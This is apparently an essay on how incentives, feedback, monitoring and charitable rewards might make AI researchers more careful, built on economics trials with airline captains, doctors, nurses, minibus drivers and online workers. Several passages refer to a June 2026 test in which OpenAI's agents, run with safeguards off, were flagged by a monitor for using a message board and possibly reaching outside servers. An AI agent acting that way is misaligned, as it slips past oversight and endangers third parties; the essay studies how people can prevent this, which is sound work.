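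But the airline saved $6.1 million on fuel, so it had a good reason to run the programme even if it cared nothing about the climate. Each tonne of fuel saved was worth $786 to Virgin and between $66 and $252 to everybody else. A selfish airline would accept any fuel-saving measure that cost less than $786 a tonne. The only worthwhile measures it would reject are those that cost more than that but less than the combined benefit of about $850 to $1,040.

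The experiment tested no measures in that range. Postage for its letters cost $855 per group, which excludes staff time, and the airline's fuel efficiency manager described the work as "quite labor and time-intensive". The 2017 draft stressed that the programme cut carbon dioxide at minus $250 a tonne, cheaper than any other method the economists knew of. That figure is roughly the price of jet fuel divided by 3.15. It shows that the airline had been wasting money, but not that captains or the airline would give anything up for other people.

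The scheme narrowed the gap between the company's interests and its employees', and outsiders gained because their interests happened to match the company's. The economists later dropped the subtitle but kept the suggestion that governments and firms could tackle externalities by targeting workers.

A better argument for that suggestion is that Virgin already paid the full price of its fuel, yet its captains still missed most of the chances to save it. A carbon tax would have made fuel more expensive for the airline, but captains do not pay the airline's bills, so part of the tax's effect might never have reached them. Gosnell and colleagues concluded that a theoretically ideal tax will cut pollution too little when firms have this problem.

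The same could happen if courts made AI companies pay for the damage their experiments do to others, since the researchers themselves would not pay. Internal incentives would then usefully add to liability, but the airline experiment gives no reason to think they could replace it.

### What nobody could measure

Fuel is also a safety margin, so rewarding captains for carrying and burning less of it could make flying more dangerous. The designers chose only behaviours within the airline's safety rules, told captains in the letters that safety came first, and capped targets at 90%, which left captains room to use their judgement. Virgin told the economists that there were no fuel-related safety incidents during or after the study.

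Gosnell and colleagues acknowledged that they had no detailed safety data and so could not test for subtle changes in safety or risk-taking, which they called a shortcoming. They also could not check whether captains had neglected tasks that nobody was scoring, a danger that economists call the multitask problem. Their punctuality data showed that delays became slightly less common.

The absence of incidents is only mildly reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that the scheme had added a one in a million chance per flight of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected cost would be $1,000 per flight, about twice the $470 or so that the airline saved on fuel. But the chance of such an accident happening during the study would have been only about 1.3%, so the economists would almost certainly still have seen no accidents.

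There is no sign that this happened, and the behaviours sound safe. But although the experiment measured a small, frequent saving very precisely, it could not measure a rare disaster. In AI safety, people usually care about the rare disaster, so a scheme that looked this successful could still be a bad one.

### Five conditions that made it workable

Virgin could see fairly well what its captains did but could not pay them for it. AI companies can offer very large rewards but often cannot tell which researchers have been careful. Five features of flying made the airline's job easier.

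Captains had a formula for how much fuel to load, and the airline could say without much argument that they should follow it every time. The right action was less clear when a monitoring tool flagged OpenAI's agents on 27 June 2026, because the on-call staff had to decide what the alert meant before they could know whether to stop the run.

The airline could also see an outcome on every flight, because equipment on the aircraft recorded fuel at several points in the journey. Faulty or full memory cards lost the taxi data for 37% of flights, but captains could not influence which flights were affected. An experiment at an AI company may leave no comparable record of whether it put anyone at risk.

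The co-pilot shared the work, but the captain alone was responsible for the final decisions, so it made sense to send the captain the letter. At OpenAI, different people could design the test environment, decide to leave safeguards off and respond to alerts, and a score for the whole test would not show any of them what to do differently.

Captains got feedback quickly. The economists usually had each month's data within two weeks of the month's end, and returned the feedback reports within a day. Captains could read about their February flights in mid-March, while they could still improve that month. Researchers could get feedback just as fast on some AI precautions, such as confirming before each test that the agents cannot reach the internet. It may take far longer to find out whether a new training method has made a model dangerous.

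Finally, Virgin had a financial reason to collect the data, write the letters and keep going, because every tonne of fuel it saved was worth $786. Even so, part of the push came from the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which the airline's fuel efficiency manager said had driven the need for better data. An AI company, by contrast, would lose $30,000 each time it persuaded a researcher to run the $50,000 safety check from the earlier example.

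## Does feedback work when the harm falls on strangers and not on the employer?

Virgin Atlantic kept $786 for every tonne of fuel its captains saved, so its experiment could not show whether staff take the same care when the benefit goes to strangers. Medicine and road transport are closer to that case. A doctor who prescribes a useless antibiotic, a nurse who skips hand gel and a driver who overtakes on a blind bend put most of the risk on other people, and their employers pay for only part of the resulting harm.

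### Antibiotics for a cold

Every course of antibiotics gives bacteria that the drug cannot kill a chance to spread. This mostly harms later patients, whose infections no longer respond to treatment, rather than the doctor or the clinic. Doctors still prescribe antibiotics for colds and flu, which are viral, so antibiotics cannot cure them. The patient taking them may also have side effects, which gives a doctor a reason for restraint even without thinking of strangers.

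A randomised trial published in JAMA in 2016 tested three ways of discouraging these prescriptions. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles took part for 18 months. Each practice got from none to all three of the interventions, and all the clinicians had some teaching on the prescribing guidelines.

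Under "suggested alternatives", the electronic health record showed the doctor treatments other than antibiotics. Under "accountable justification", it prompted the doctor to type a reason for the antibiotic, and that reason stayed in the patient's record for colleagues to see. Under "peer comparison", the doctor got a monthly email comparing his or her rate of inappropriate prescribing with the lowest rates among clinicians.

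Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the one with no intervention. It fell significantly further when doctors had to justify prescriptions in writing or saw how they compared with colleagues, but not when they were shown a list of other treatments. Neither of the two interventions that worked relied on a bonus.

In *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the same clinicians for a year after the interventions stopped. The table shows the share of visits at which doctors prescribed an antibiotic the patient did not need.

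| Group | When the interventions stopped | A year later | Gap below control, at the stop and a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points, then 3.0 |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points, then 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points, then 5.5 |

These gaps are unadjusted, and the groups may have started at different levels, so the figures are only a rough guide to what each intervention achieved. Still, most of the gap for written justification had disappeared within a year, while peer comparison kept more than half of its gap and was the only intervention still significantly better than control. Linder and colleagues suggested that doctors quickly notice when an on-screen prompt disappears, whereas the peer comparison emails may have led them to see careful prescribing as part of being a good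 doctor.

I would be cautious about relying on that contrast. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports that, relative to control, the justification group lost 6.5 points over the year (uncertainty range 4.2 to 8.8) and the comparison group lost 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7). Those ranges overlap a good deal, and the clinicians were volunteers.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller, randomised pilot of the same three interventions, and its results are a reason for caution about evidence of this kind. Antibiotic prescribing for the clearly inappropriate cases fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the fall. The cause may have been the teaching session, the doctors' knowledge that they were in a trial, or something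 else that was changing at the time. Without random assignment, the people running the scheme would probably have credited it with the fall.

### Letters to English doctors

*Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) was the largest and simplest of these experiments. It covered 1,581 general practices in England whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area, half of them chosen at random to receive a letter. In September 2014 the Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor, wrote to all 3,227 GPs in the chosen practices. She told them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices nearby and listed three things they could do about it: advise patients on self-care, offer a prescription to use later if needed, and talk to the other prescribers in the practice. The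 remaining practices did not get the letter until six months later.

Over those six months, the practices that got the letter dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients (adjusted for age and sex), against 131.3 in the others. That is 3.3% fewer, or about 73,000 items across the country and about 23 per letter.

Every letter compared the recipient's practice with others, came from an eminent sender and gave practical advice, so the trial could not separate the effects of the three. It also counted items dispensed but did not assess whether each patient needed one. The doctors who cut back may have refused some patients who would have benefited.

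The same trial included posters and leaflets for patients, on the theory that doctors prescribe unnecessarily because patients pressure them, or seem to. The designers' research had suggested telling patients how they themselves could be affected in the future. The posters had no significant effect on prescribing.

The Chief Medical Officer now writes to the highest prescribers every year. A later randomised trial, *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, tested a similar letter on practices whose prescribing had instead risen by more than 4% a year for two years. In March 2018 half of them received a letter stating that 80% of practices in England had reduced or stabilised their prescribing, but it made no difference. Perhaps doctors are bothered more by hearing that they prescribe a lot than by hearing that their prescribing has risen. The timing may also have hurt, since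 the first letter arrived just before the winter rush for antibiotics and this one arrived near the end of it.

Newer studies mostly suggest that feedback has a real but modest effect, which fades unless the feedback continues. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, published in 2024, covered 260,900 visits at 29 American practices that had tried teaching and peer comparison. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits beforehand, 23.0% while the feedback ran and 28.9% in the 14 months after it stopped, so about half of the improvement was lost. The study compared periods and had no randomised control group, so the warning from the pilot applies to it. A 2025 review of prescribing dashboards, *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards to optimize prescribing in general practice*, found a significant effect in three of the eight antibiotic studies, all of which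 had combined the feedback with teaching.

So feedback can reduce a harm that falls mostly on strangers, even where the employer saves almost nothing. But the doctors' task was easy in one respect, because their own profession had told them not to prescribe antibiotics for colds. Withholding the drugs took a few minutes of conversation with a disappointed patient, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model launch.

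### Soap, signs and sensors

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis ordered staff at the Vienna General Hospital to wash their hands, and the death rate from childbed fever fell from 18.3% to 1.3%. *It's Not All About Me* (Grant and Hofmann, 2011) reports that hospital staff still commonly wash their hands less than half as often as they should. The paper tests whether reminding staff whom the washing protects gets them to wash more.

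In the first experiment, researchers put one of three signs, chosen at random, above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", another replaced "you" with "patients", and the third was the hospital's own slogan, "Gel in, wash out". Cleaning staff who did not know the purpose of the experiment weighed the bags of soap and gel two weeks before the signs went up and two weeks after. Use rose from 37% to 54% of a bag at dispensers with the sign about patients and barely changed at the others.

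Grant and Hofmann's explanation is that medical staff think they are personally immune but don't make the same mistake about patients. Staff meet germs every day, seldom fall ill, and can't trace an illness to a particular time they didn't wash their hands. AI researchers who have run hundreds of experiments without being harmed may think similarly. If so, reminding them whose servers a test might reach could be more effective than reminding them that a disaster would hurt them too, and trying it seems to carry little risk.

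The second experiment is less convincing than its summary suggests. Grant and Hofmann paired eight hospital units by type of patient and gave one unit in each pair the sign about patients and the other the sign about the staff themselves. Trained nurses secretly recorded how often staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient. The rate rose from 80.7% to 89.2% with the sign about patients and fell from 80.0% to 79.7% with the other. The rise was statistically significant and the fall was not, but comparing the signs requires testing the difference between the two changes. That difference is 8.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points because there were only 567 observations, so it could be due to chance.

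Physicians' rate rose by 20 points with the sign about patients and by 15 with the sign about themselves. Both numbers rest on fewer than 30 observations in each period, so they are weak evidence that the appeal to conscience worked better.

Grant and Hofmann acknowledged that two weeks is short, and that the effects of hand-washing campaigns often fade. They also estimated that each experiment had prevented between two and nine infections, saving the hospital $9,000 to $30,000. Hospitals therefore have some financial interest in hand-washing, though patients have the larger stake.

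A much bigger study, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), examined what happened over years at hospitals that had installed electronic systems to record whether each member of staff cleaned their hands. It covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

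Monitoring greatly increased hand washing. The gains grew for nearly two years and then gradually shrank, although the system was still running. Units where staff already washed their hands fairly often improved more than other units. This fits the economists' explanation of the airline results, that monitoring works on people who already accept the standard.

When nine units later switched the monitoring off, hand washing there fell below its level before monitoring began. Virgin's captains, by contrast, kept flying more efficiently after their study ended, perhaps because the aircraft still recorded fuel and the captains had no sign that anyone had stopped looking. Hospital staff may have noticed that the monitoring had stopped, just as Linder and colleagues thought doctors noticed when a prompt disappeared from the screen.

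That doesn't explain why the units ended up worse than they started. Staff who used to wash their hands out of conscience may have come to do it because a machine was counting, and so had neither reason once the counting stopped. Or they may have concluded that a hospital which stops measuring something no longer cares about it. The nine units may also have had problems anyway, since hospitals did not choose them at random. If either of the first two explanations is right, an AI company that tries monitoring for a year and then drops it could be worse off than one that never started. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers concluded that electronic monitoring "is not a panacea" and has to fit with an organisation's norms, culture and leadership.

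### What minibus owners did with the data

Doctors and nurses have a professional duty to protect patients. Nairobi's minibuses, called matatus, are a harder case. A driver typically pays the owner an agreed sum to use the vehicle for the day and keeps any fares beyond that, so the driver gains from racing to the next stop. The owner pays for repairs, and passengers and other road users bear most of the danger.

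Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted minibuses with tracking devices and randomly chose which owners could see the data on a mobile app. *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), an early version of the paper, reports that the 255 vehicles each had a different owner and that the devices recorded each vehicle's location, productivity and how safely it was driven. The owners might not have made good use of the data. Kelley, writing for the World Bank, pointed out that managers may not know how to use new information, and that weak legal institutions can leave a company with no credible way to punish bad behaviour.

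Owners who could see the data used it to strike a new bargain with drivers, asking for a smaller daily sum in exchange for more effort and less risk. Drivers worked longer hours and did less of the risky driving "associated with higher repair costs" (Kelley, Lane and Schoenholzer 2020, *Monitoring in Target Contracts*). The owners' costs fell and their profits rose.

Repair costs matter here because they fall on the owner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has two bad habits, each of which earns him an extra $4 a day in fares. Cutting across a rough verge to avoid traffic costs the owner $6 a day in repairs. Overtaking on blind bends costs the owner $1 a day in expected damage and everyone else $10. An owner who can see both habits will gladly take $4 or $5 off the daily sum the driver pays him to end the first. Although he also has the information he needs to protect strangers,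 he won't give up $4 to end the second habit, because that would save him only $1.

Reducing the first habit may also make the roads safer, if drivers who protect the suspension also drive more carefully in general. But lower repair bills are poor evidence of fewer injuries, especially when drivers spend longer on the road. If a driver works 10% more hours and has 5% fewer accidents per hour, accidents rise by about 4.5%. The 2020 paper's estimate that society gained overall depends on the owners' lower costs.

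A company that starts watching its AI researchers more carefully is in a similar position. It will learn about both the mistakes that waste its computing power and those that endanger other companies, but it will have a financial reason to correct mainly the first kind. An insurer or regulator that saw the same data might act differently because it would be concerned with different losses.

Still, the Nairobi owners made reckless shortcuts less necessary by reducing the amount a driver had to bring in each day. At OpenAI, where release dates reportedly set the pace of testing, a manager who wanted more careful tests could similarly start by giving the team another week.

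### Justification, comparison and monitoring in AI research

Peer comparison has the best record in the antibiotic trials after the feedback stops, but it would be awkward to use on researchers. Neighbouring doctors both see many patients with colds, so their prescribing rates are roughly comparable. Even there, a commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* objected that some doctors prescribe more because of who their patients are. Two AI researchers may each run only a handful of experiments, on quite different things. A researcher who tests whether models can break into computers will look more dangerous than one who tests whether they can do algebra, but may well be more careful.

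Comparing people with their peers can also hurt them. Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist who was not involved in the antibiotic trial, told CIDRAP that it probably worked because "physicians are competitive AND public shaming works". The commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal worried that letters could leave doctors feeling over-criticised. These are opinions, but the harm they describe is plausible, and a trial that counts only prescriptions would not detect it. The happiness of the airline's captains is weak evidence against it, because their letters compared them with their own past records and the airline had promised not to draw up a league table. An AI company that ranked its researchers by carelessness would also give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

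Monitoring doesn't require comparable colleagues, but it does require an action that somebody can record and that everyone agrees is right, such as cleaning one's hands or checking that a test environment has no route to the internet. A company could record that internet check for every test. It should expect to keep doing so indefinitely, and to find new ways of keeping staff interested after the first year or two. Monitoring is much less useful for deciding whether an experiment should go ahead at all, because all that can be counted is that somebody made the decision.

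A written justification suits that decision better, since nobody has to measure the outcome, wait for a disaster or estimate its probability. The company only has to specify which choices researchers must justify, such as switching off a safeguard, giving agents a way onto the internet or restarting a test after an alert, and put the reasons where colleagues will read them. The effect wore off when the prompt disappeared, but this is a minor drawback here because a company could keep the prompt permanently. AI researchers already have some practice writing ethics statements for their papers, though usually after the research is finished.

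The antibiotic trial largely avoided the problem that a risky choice can have a respectable justification. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold has to write down a reason that any colleague will recognise as weak. OpenAI left some safeguards off to measure its models' full abilities, which is a respectable reason, and a researcher asked to justify the choice would have given it. The company would need to ask more specifically who outside it could be hurt, what stops the agents from reaching them, and how the researcher knows that this protection works. The last question is the most likely to make someone go back and check the network settings.

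The same request might have helped on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. To write down why the message board was harmless, they would have had to say what the agents were using it for. If they didn't know, they and anyone who read the note would have realized this. But someone with the authority to stop the test and some reason to care about Hugging Face would still have had to read it.

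## Do rewards paid to charity make employees more careful of others?

Reading a colleague's reasons for a risky test does little good unless the reader cares about the people the test might hurt. An employer can try to appeal to that concern with a prosocial incentive, such as giving to charity when its staff do well. Virgin Atlantic's small donations made no clear difference to how its captains flew. Other economists have tried donations of different sizes, donations with and without conditions, and public credit instead of money.

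### Why a donation might work, and why it might backfire

People may simply enjoy giving. Economists call this pleasure a "warm glow", and it depends more on the act of giving than on how much good the gift does. If it motivates employees, a small donation should work nearly as well as a large one.

A donation may also improve an employee's reputation or self-respect. If it works through reputation, its effect should depend on whether colleagues find out. Or employees may take the donation as a sign that their employer means well, and work harder in return. They would then care why the employer was giving, and a donation that obviously served the company could annoy them.

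Concern for reputation can also make a reward backfire. The economists Bénabou and Tirole argue that rewards of money or praise create doubt about why somebody did a good deed. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers run an optional safety check, and their colleagues think well of them for it. The company then starts paying $200 per check. Ten more researchers run it for the money, but colleagues can no longer tell who is being conscientious, so 20 of the original 60 stop running it. The company now pays for 50 checks, when it used to get 60 for free. Economists call this crowding out. A donation should cause less of it than a bonus, because colleagues know the researcher doesn't keep the money.

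The other danger is moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing something good or getting credit for it. A researcher who has just earned $50 for a malaria charity by completing a checklist might feel they have been responsible enough that day, and then skim the logs instead of reading them carefully.

### Does a bigger donation buy more effort?

In *Working for the “warm glow”* (Imas, 2014), people squeezed a grip-strength meter to earn money for either themselves or charity. When the sums were small, they tried harder for charity than for themselves. Larger sums made them try harder for themselves but not for charity, so the difference disappeared. People seemed to anticipate this, since they chose to work for charity when the pay was low and for themselves when it was high.

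Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014), in *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, found something similar in a job closer to office work. They paid 320 students at the University of Southampton to type the details of academic articles into a database over four one-hour sessions, which most did at home. Everyone started at 2.5p per correct entry. In the second and third sessions, some students also earned money for a charity of their choice, either a flat £10 or a rate of 5p, 10p or 15p per entry.

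The donations raised productivity by about 13%. It made no detectable difference whether the charity got 5p or 15p per entry, or whether the donation depended on the student's work. Tonin and Vlassopoulos concluded that the students were not trying to maximise what the charity received. They think the donation made a dull job feel as if it had a social purpose.

If AI researchers respond in the same way, a company could try donations cheaply but would find it hard to strengthen their effect. It could not, for example, offset the pressure of an approaching launch by doubling the gift. But the trial's largest donation was only about £14 for an hour's work, and a researcher might respond quite differently to a gift that could pay for a new clinic.

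The students who typed slowly at first improved by about 30%, while the faster half did not respond to donations or to higher pay for themselves. The faster typists may already have been near their limit, as AI researchers who work until midnight before a launch may be. If so, a safety incentive would have to change how those researchers spend their time, because they could not work much longer hours.

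The typing trial also offers a little evidence about care. At the start, students made mistakes in about 8% of their entries. With donations, the number of correct entries rose by about as much as the total number, so students worked faster without becoming noticeably more accurate.

### Stars for hairdressers

Employers can also reward people with public recognition. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014), in *No margin, no mission?*, compared recognition with money as a reward in Lusaka, Zambia, where about one adult in seven had HIV. A public health organisation trained 771 hairdressers and barbers to explain and sell female condoms to their customers. Selling them took effort because few customers knew the product. Much of the benefit went to people who never entered the salon.

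The economists divided the city into neighbourhoods and randomly assigned one of four schemes to each. Some stylists worked as volunteers, some kept 10% of the price of each pack they sold, and some kept 90%. The rest got a star for each pack, stamped on a large paper thermometer in the salon that was labelled as a measure of the stylist's contribution to the community's health. They could also earn a certificate, presented at a ceremony, by selling more than 216 packs in a year.

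Stylists who earned stars sold about 15 packs each over the year, while those in the other three groups sold 7 or 8. The effect did not fade over time. To check whether the thermometers worked as advertising, the economists put similar ones in some of the other salons, with stars showing average sales in the area. Those had no effect. All the stylists, including the volunteers, heard every month how many acts of sex their sales might have made safer, so that information alone can't explain the effect of the stars.

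The payments had little effect, but they were very small. A stylist on the 90% margin earned about 9 US cents a pack, or roughly 73 cents over the whole year at average sales, slightly more than the price of one haircut. The trial therefore shows that public credit can work better than a trivial payment. Ashraf and colleagues expected that a large enough payment would work better than the stars.

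They also tested whether the rewards crowded out stylists' existing motivation to help. During training, each stylist received 12,500 kwacha (about $2.50) and could give any part of it to a charity caring for people with HIV. Those who gave more than the median later sold more condoms and responded more strongly to both money and stars. Crowding out would predict a weaker response from them, because the people who care most have the most motivation to lose. The stars also seemed to work better where more neighbouring salons were earning them, which suggests that stylists cared how they compared with their peers.

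### When workers doubt the employer's motives

Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, tested whether workers respond to an employer's reasons for giving. An Italian firm hired about 3,000 people to write English slogans for its products through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short jobs. Each worker had to write three slogans and could then write three more.

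The firm offered some workers a bonus and others a donation to charity, each worth half their basic pay. Some had to write the extra slogans to trigger the payment, while for others the firm paid regardless. A comparison group got no offer. The table shows how each offer changed the share of workers who wrote more than three slogans, in percentage points relative to the comparison group.

| | Paid only for extra slogans | Paid regardless |
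|---|---|---|
| Bonus to the worker | +23 | +9 |
| Donation to charity | −12 | −8 |

Both kinds of donation made workers do less. Making the donation conditional seems to have reduced their work slightly further, although that difference could be due to chance. The result was clearer among workers who did not much care about charity, where the condition lowered the share who wrote extra slogans by 11 percentage points and workers were also less satisfied with the firm's choice. Cassar and Meier think that a conditional donation looked like a way to get more work out of people, so workers who did not value the cause saw it only as manipulation.

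That does not explain why the unconditional donation also backfired. Workers may have wished the firm had given them the money instead. The comparison group did not know there was any money to spare, so they had no reason to feel resentful.

Most earlier trials had found that donations increase effort. Cassar and Meier suggest that the results differ because writing slogans is more interesting than typing references, so people already worked hard at it and a donation could add little. AI research probably resembles slogan-writing in this respect. Cassar and Meier also suggest that people in the earlier trials knew they were in an experiment and had no real employer whose motives they could question. This explanation seems no better than the first, because Virgin's captains had a real employer and there was no sign that the donations annoyed them.

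### Does a generous employer get honest staff?

Donations might also affect how honest employees are when nobody can check their work. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the firm gave to charity. They interpreted this as moral licensing, meaning that the good deed made workers feel entitled to cheat a little.

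In an earlier version of that paper, the effect was statistically significant only when the firm described its donation as "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project", as Burbano and Chiles (2018) pointed out in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. Those words give workers part of the credit, which licensing requires, so the result still fits the theory. But it may not apply to an employer that announces a donation in its own name.

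Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in their own experiment. They hired people online to make market research calls and report what happened. The workers did not know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could see which calls had taken place. Each worker had five voicemails to leave. Those who had read about their employer's social programme made 0.65 fewer false reports of calls on average, and those who had signed an honour code made a similar 0.54 fewer. Neither measure stopped people from claiming bonuses they had not earned.

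In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, people said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good. The one sign of licensing Burbano and Chiles found in the calling experiment was that workers who said they volunteered for charities lied more. A person's own good deeds may license lying when an employer's do not, but this evidence relies on workers' own reports of volunteering.

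Falsely reporting a phone call is much like ticking off a safety check that nobody ran, so an AI company has reason to care which of these results is more typical. The trials cannot settle that, and in both the dishonesty harmed the employer. A researcher who feels loyal to a generous company might be more honest with its managers but also more willing to help them hide an accident.

### A reward that goes to others, or a reward for not harming them

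Who receives a reward and what it is for are separate choices, although the word "prosocial" makes them easy to confuse. Suppose an AI company gives $1,000 to a hospital whenever a researcher finishes an evaluation. The money helps patients, but it gives the researcher another reason to finish quickly and makes an outside company like Hugging Face no safer. If the AI company instead paid the researcher $1,000 for finding a hole in the test environment, the researcher would keep all the money, but the work it rewarded would protect outsiders.

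The trials with grip strength, typing and slogans all rewarded ordinary output. They show that donations can sometimes make people produce more. An AI company needs a safety incentive to make researchers less likely to harm third parties, and none of the trials measured whether donations had that effect on workers.

The hairdressers and airline captains are closer to the AI case because their tasks benefited people outside the organisation. But selling a condom is a good deed that a stylist can see and count. A careful experiment usually ends with nothing happening, so it is hard to get a warm glow from it. The company might have to create that feeling by telling researchers whom a particular check protects, much as the hospital did with its signs about patients.

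### Researchers who already have strong views

Many AI researchers hold firm opinions about the risks of their work, so a scheme that assumes they don't care could offend the people it most needs. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, made a broader version of this argument in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). He distinguished measures that push AI developers from outside, such as regulations and rewards, from measures that make them want to build safer systems. Outside measures usually assume that developers would not otherwise choose safe designs. Baum argued that developers' reactions can decide whether a measure succeeds, and that some measures make things worse.

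His summary supports this with examples. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs work with hardly any enforcement because owners accept them. Some people believe a ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnings in protest. These examples illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it, because neither concerns AI and the second is a guess.

The trials partly support Baum. The slogan writers seem to have reacted to what they saw as the firm's motives, but the most committed hairdressers responded best to rewards. Crowding out is therefore a risk to test for rather than a reason to rule out every incentive. An AI company might reduce the risk by letting researchers choose the charity, as the Southampton students could. Some researchers think talk of catastrophe is overblown, and a compulsory gift to an AI safety group could irritate them, just as the conditional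 donation irritated slogan writers who didn't care about charity.

Anthropic has had a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. The match depends on how much employees give, not on how carefully they work, so it isn't a safety incentive. If the donation is in shares, the match also increases the charity's stake in the company's value, but that stake, like the researcher's own stock, is too small to affect everyday decisions.

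Staff who have pledged a fortune may feel they have done their part and become less careful at work. Imas's later research suggests that good deeds that cost people little are the bigger worry. He told a conference that such deeds may give people licence to avoid larger contributions later, according to UK Fundraising's *Easy 'prosocial' acts give people license to say 'I've done my bit* (2014). A researcher who ticks a box that makes the company donate $50 spends none of their own money, unlike one who gives up half their shares.

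Public credit looks more promising than either. An AI researcher with $1.5 million a year in stock will hardly notice a bonus of a few hundred dollars, just as the hairdressers hardly noticed a few cents. But the researcher may care a lot about what colleagues think. A company could publicly thank anyone who pauses a test over a reasonable doubt, even if the alarm turns out to be false. This would partly make up for the annoyance of colleagues who were waiting for the results. Bénabou and Tirole's argument implies that some researchers might start pausing tests to be thanked, and that others might suspect them of it. A company with enough research teams could test the policy by introducing it first in half of them, chosen at random.

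## What happens when the rewarded measure misses the risk?

An employer can only reward what it can observe. Colleagues notice when someone pauses a test, so the company can thank the researcher for it, but nobody sees a researcher read the logs a second time. Employees with several duties soon learn which one is rewarded and then have a reason to neglect the rest. This is the multitask problem, which the economists at Virgin Atlantic could not rule out.

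*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the standard account of this problem. It started from a debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both could be right, since a reward affects both how hard people work and what they work on.

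Their main result is that an employer should reward a task less strongly when the employee's other tasks are hard to measure. This can hold even if the employer measures the rewarded task perfectly. In one of their cases, a homeowner who hires a builder can easily check whether the job is finished on time but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and any effort spent on speed is taken from detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's effort towards speed.

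This works only if the builder does a decent job for a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a point without extra pay, so an employer needs incentives only to get more than that. The assumption seems fair for AI researchers. Many would probably read logs carefully on a salary alone if nothing else competed for their time.

### Less safety work from someone who cares just as much

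Suppose a researcher divides effort between capability work, which makes models more powerful and which the company measures, and safety work, which it does not measure. Call the two amounts a and b. The effort costs the researcher

a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2

in tiredness and lost free time. Because of the last term, each kind of work is more tiring for someone who already does a lot of the other. The company pays r for each unit of capability work. It pays nothing for safety work, but the researcher cares about outsiders and values each unit of it at 0.6.

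The researcher adds to each kind of work until a little more would cost as much as it brings. Extra capability work costs a + b/2 per unit and brings r, while extra safety work costs b + a/2 per unit and brings 0.6. Solving the two equations gives

a = (r − 0.3)/0.75 and b = (0.6 − r/2)/0.75

| Reward for capability work (r) | Capability work (a) | Safety work (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
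| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

At a reward of 1.2, the researcher still values safety work at 0.6 but does none, because they are doing so much capability work that even the first bit of safety work would add 0.6 in strain. The researcher would still report caring about safety in a survey, but a manager might conclude that they had stopped caring and needed a course on the company's values.

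Each extra unit of capability work in this example displaces half a unit of safety work. The company can gain from this trade even when it lowers the total value to everyone. Suppose a unit of capability work is worth 2 to the company, and a unit of safety work is worth 10 to everyone together but only 1 to the company (the same one-tenth share as in the earlier example of the $50,000 check). If the company raises the reward from 0.6 to 1.0, it gains 0.80. It needs only 0.27 of that to compensate the researcher for the extra effort, so it still comes out ahead. But the value to everyone together falls by 1.60.

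### Noise and distortion

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes two ways a performance measure can be bad. A measure is noisy if luck moves it up and down, which makes an employee's pay risky. It is distorted if employees can improve it without doing more of what the employer wants. Virgin's monthly scores were noisy but not very distorted, because shutting down an engine did save fuel.

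An employer can reduce noise by collecting more data, but not distortion. Ten years of test scores give a more accurate picture of a teacher than one year does, but they still leave out curiosity. Extra data can make distortion more harmful, because an employer who trusts a precise measure will probably attach more money to it. Baker argued that distortion could explain why some very precise measures carry little weight in pay.

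A count of serious security incidents at an AI company would have both faults. Such incidents are so rare that luck would determine the count in most years, and staff could lower the count by reporting fewer incidents.

### Weaker rewards, separate jobs and rules

One remedy is to weaken the reward for the measured task. In the example, cutting r from 1.0 to 0.6 raises safety work from 0.13 to 0.40 but reduces capability work by more than half. An AI company that did this alone might fall behind its rivals and lose some of its researchers to them.

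Another remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer that can divide tasks freely between two employees should give the easily measured ones to one person and the rest to the other. It can then reward the first person strongly without drawing anyone away from the unmeasured tasks. In the example, a safety specialist would do 0.6 units of safety work however much the company paid for capability work.

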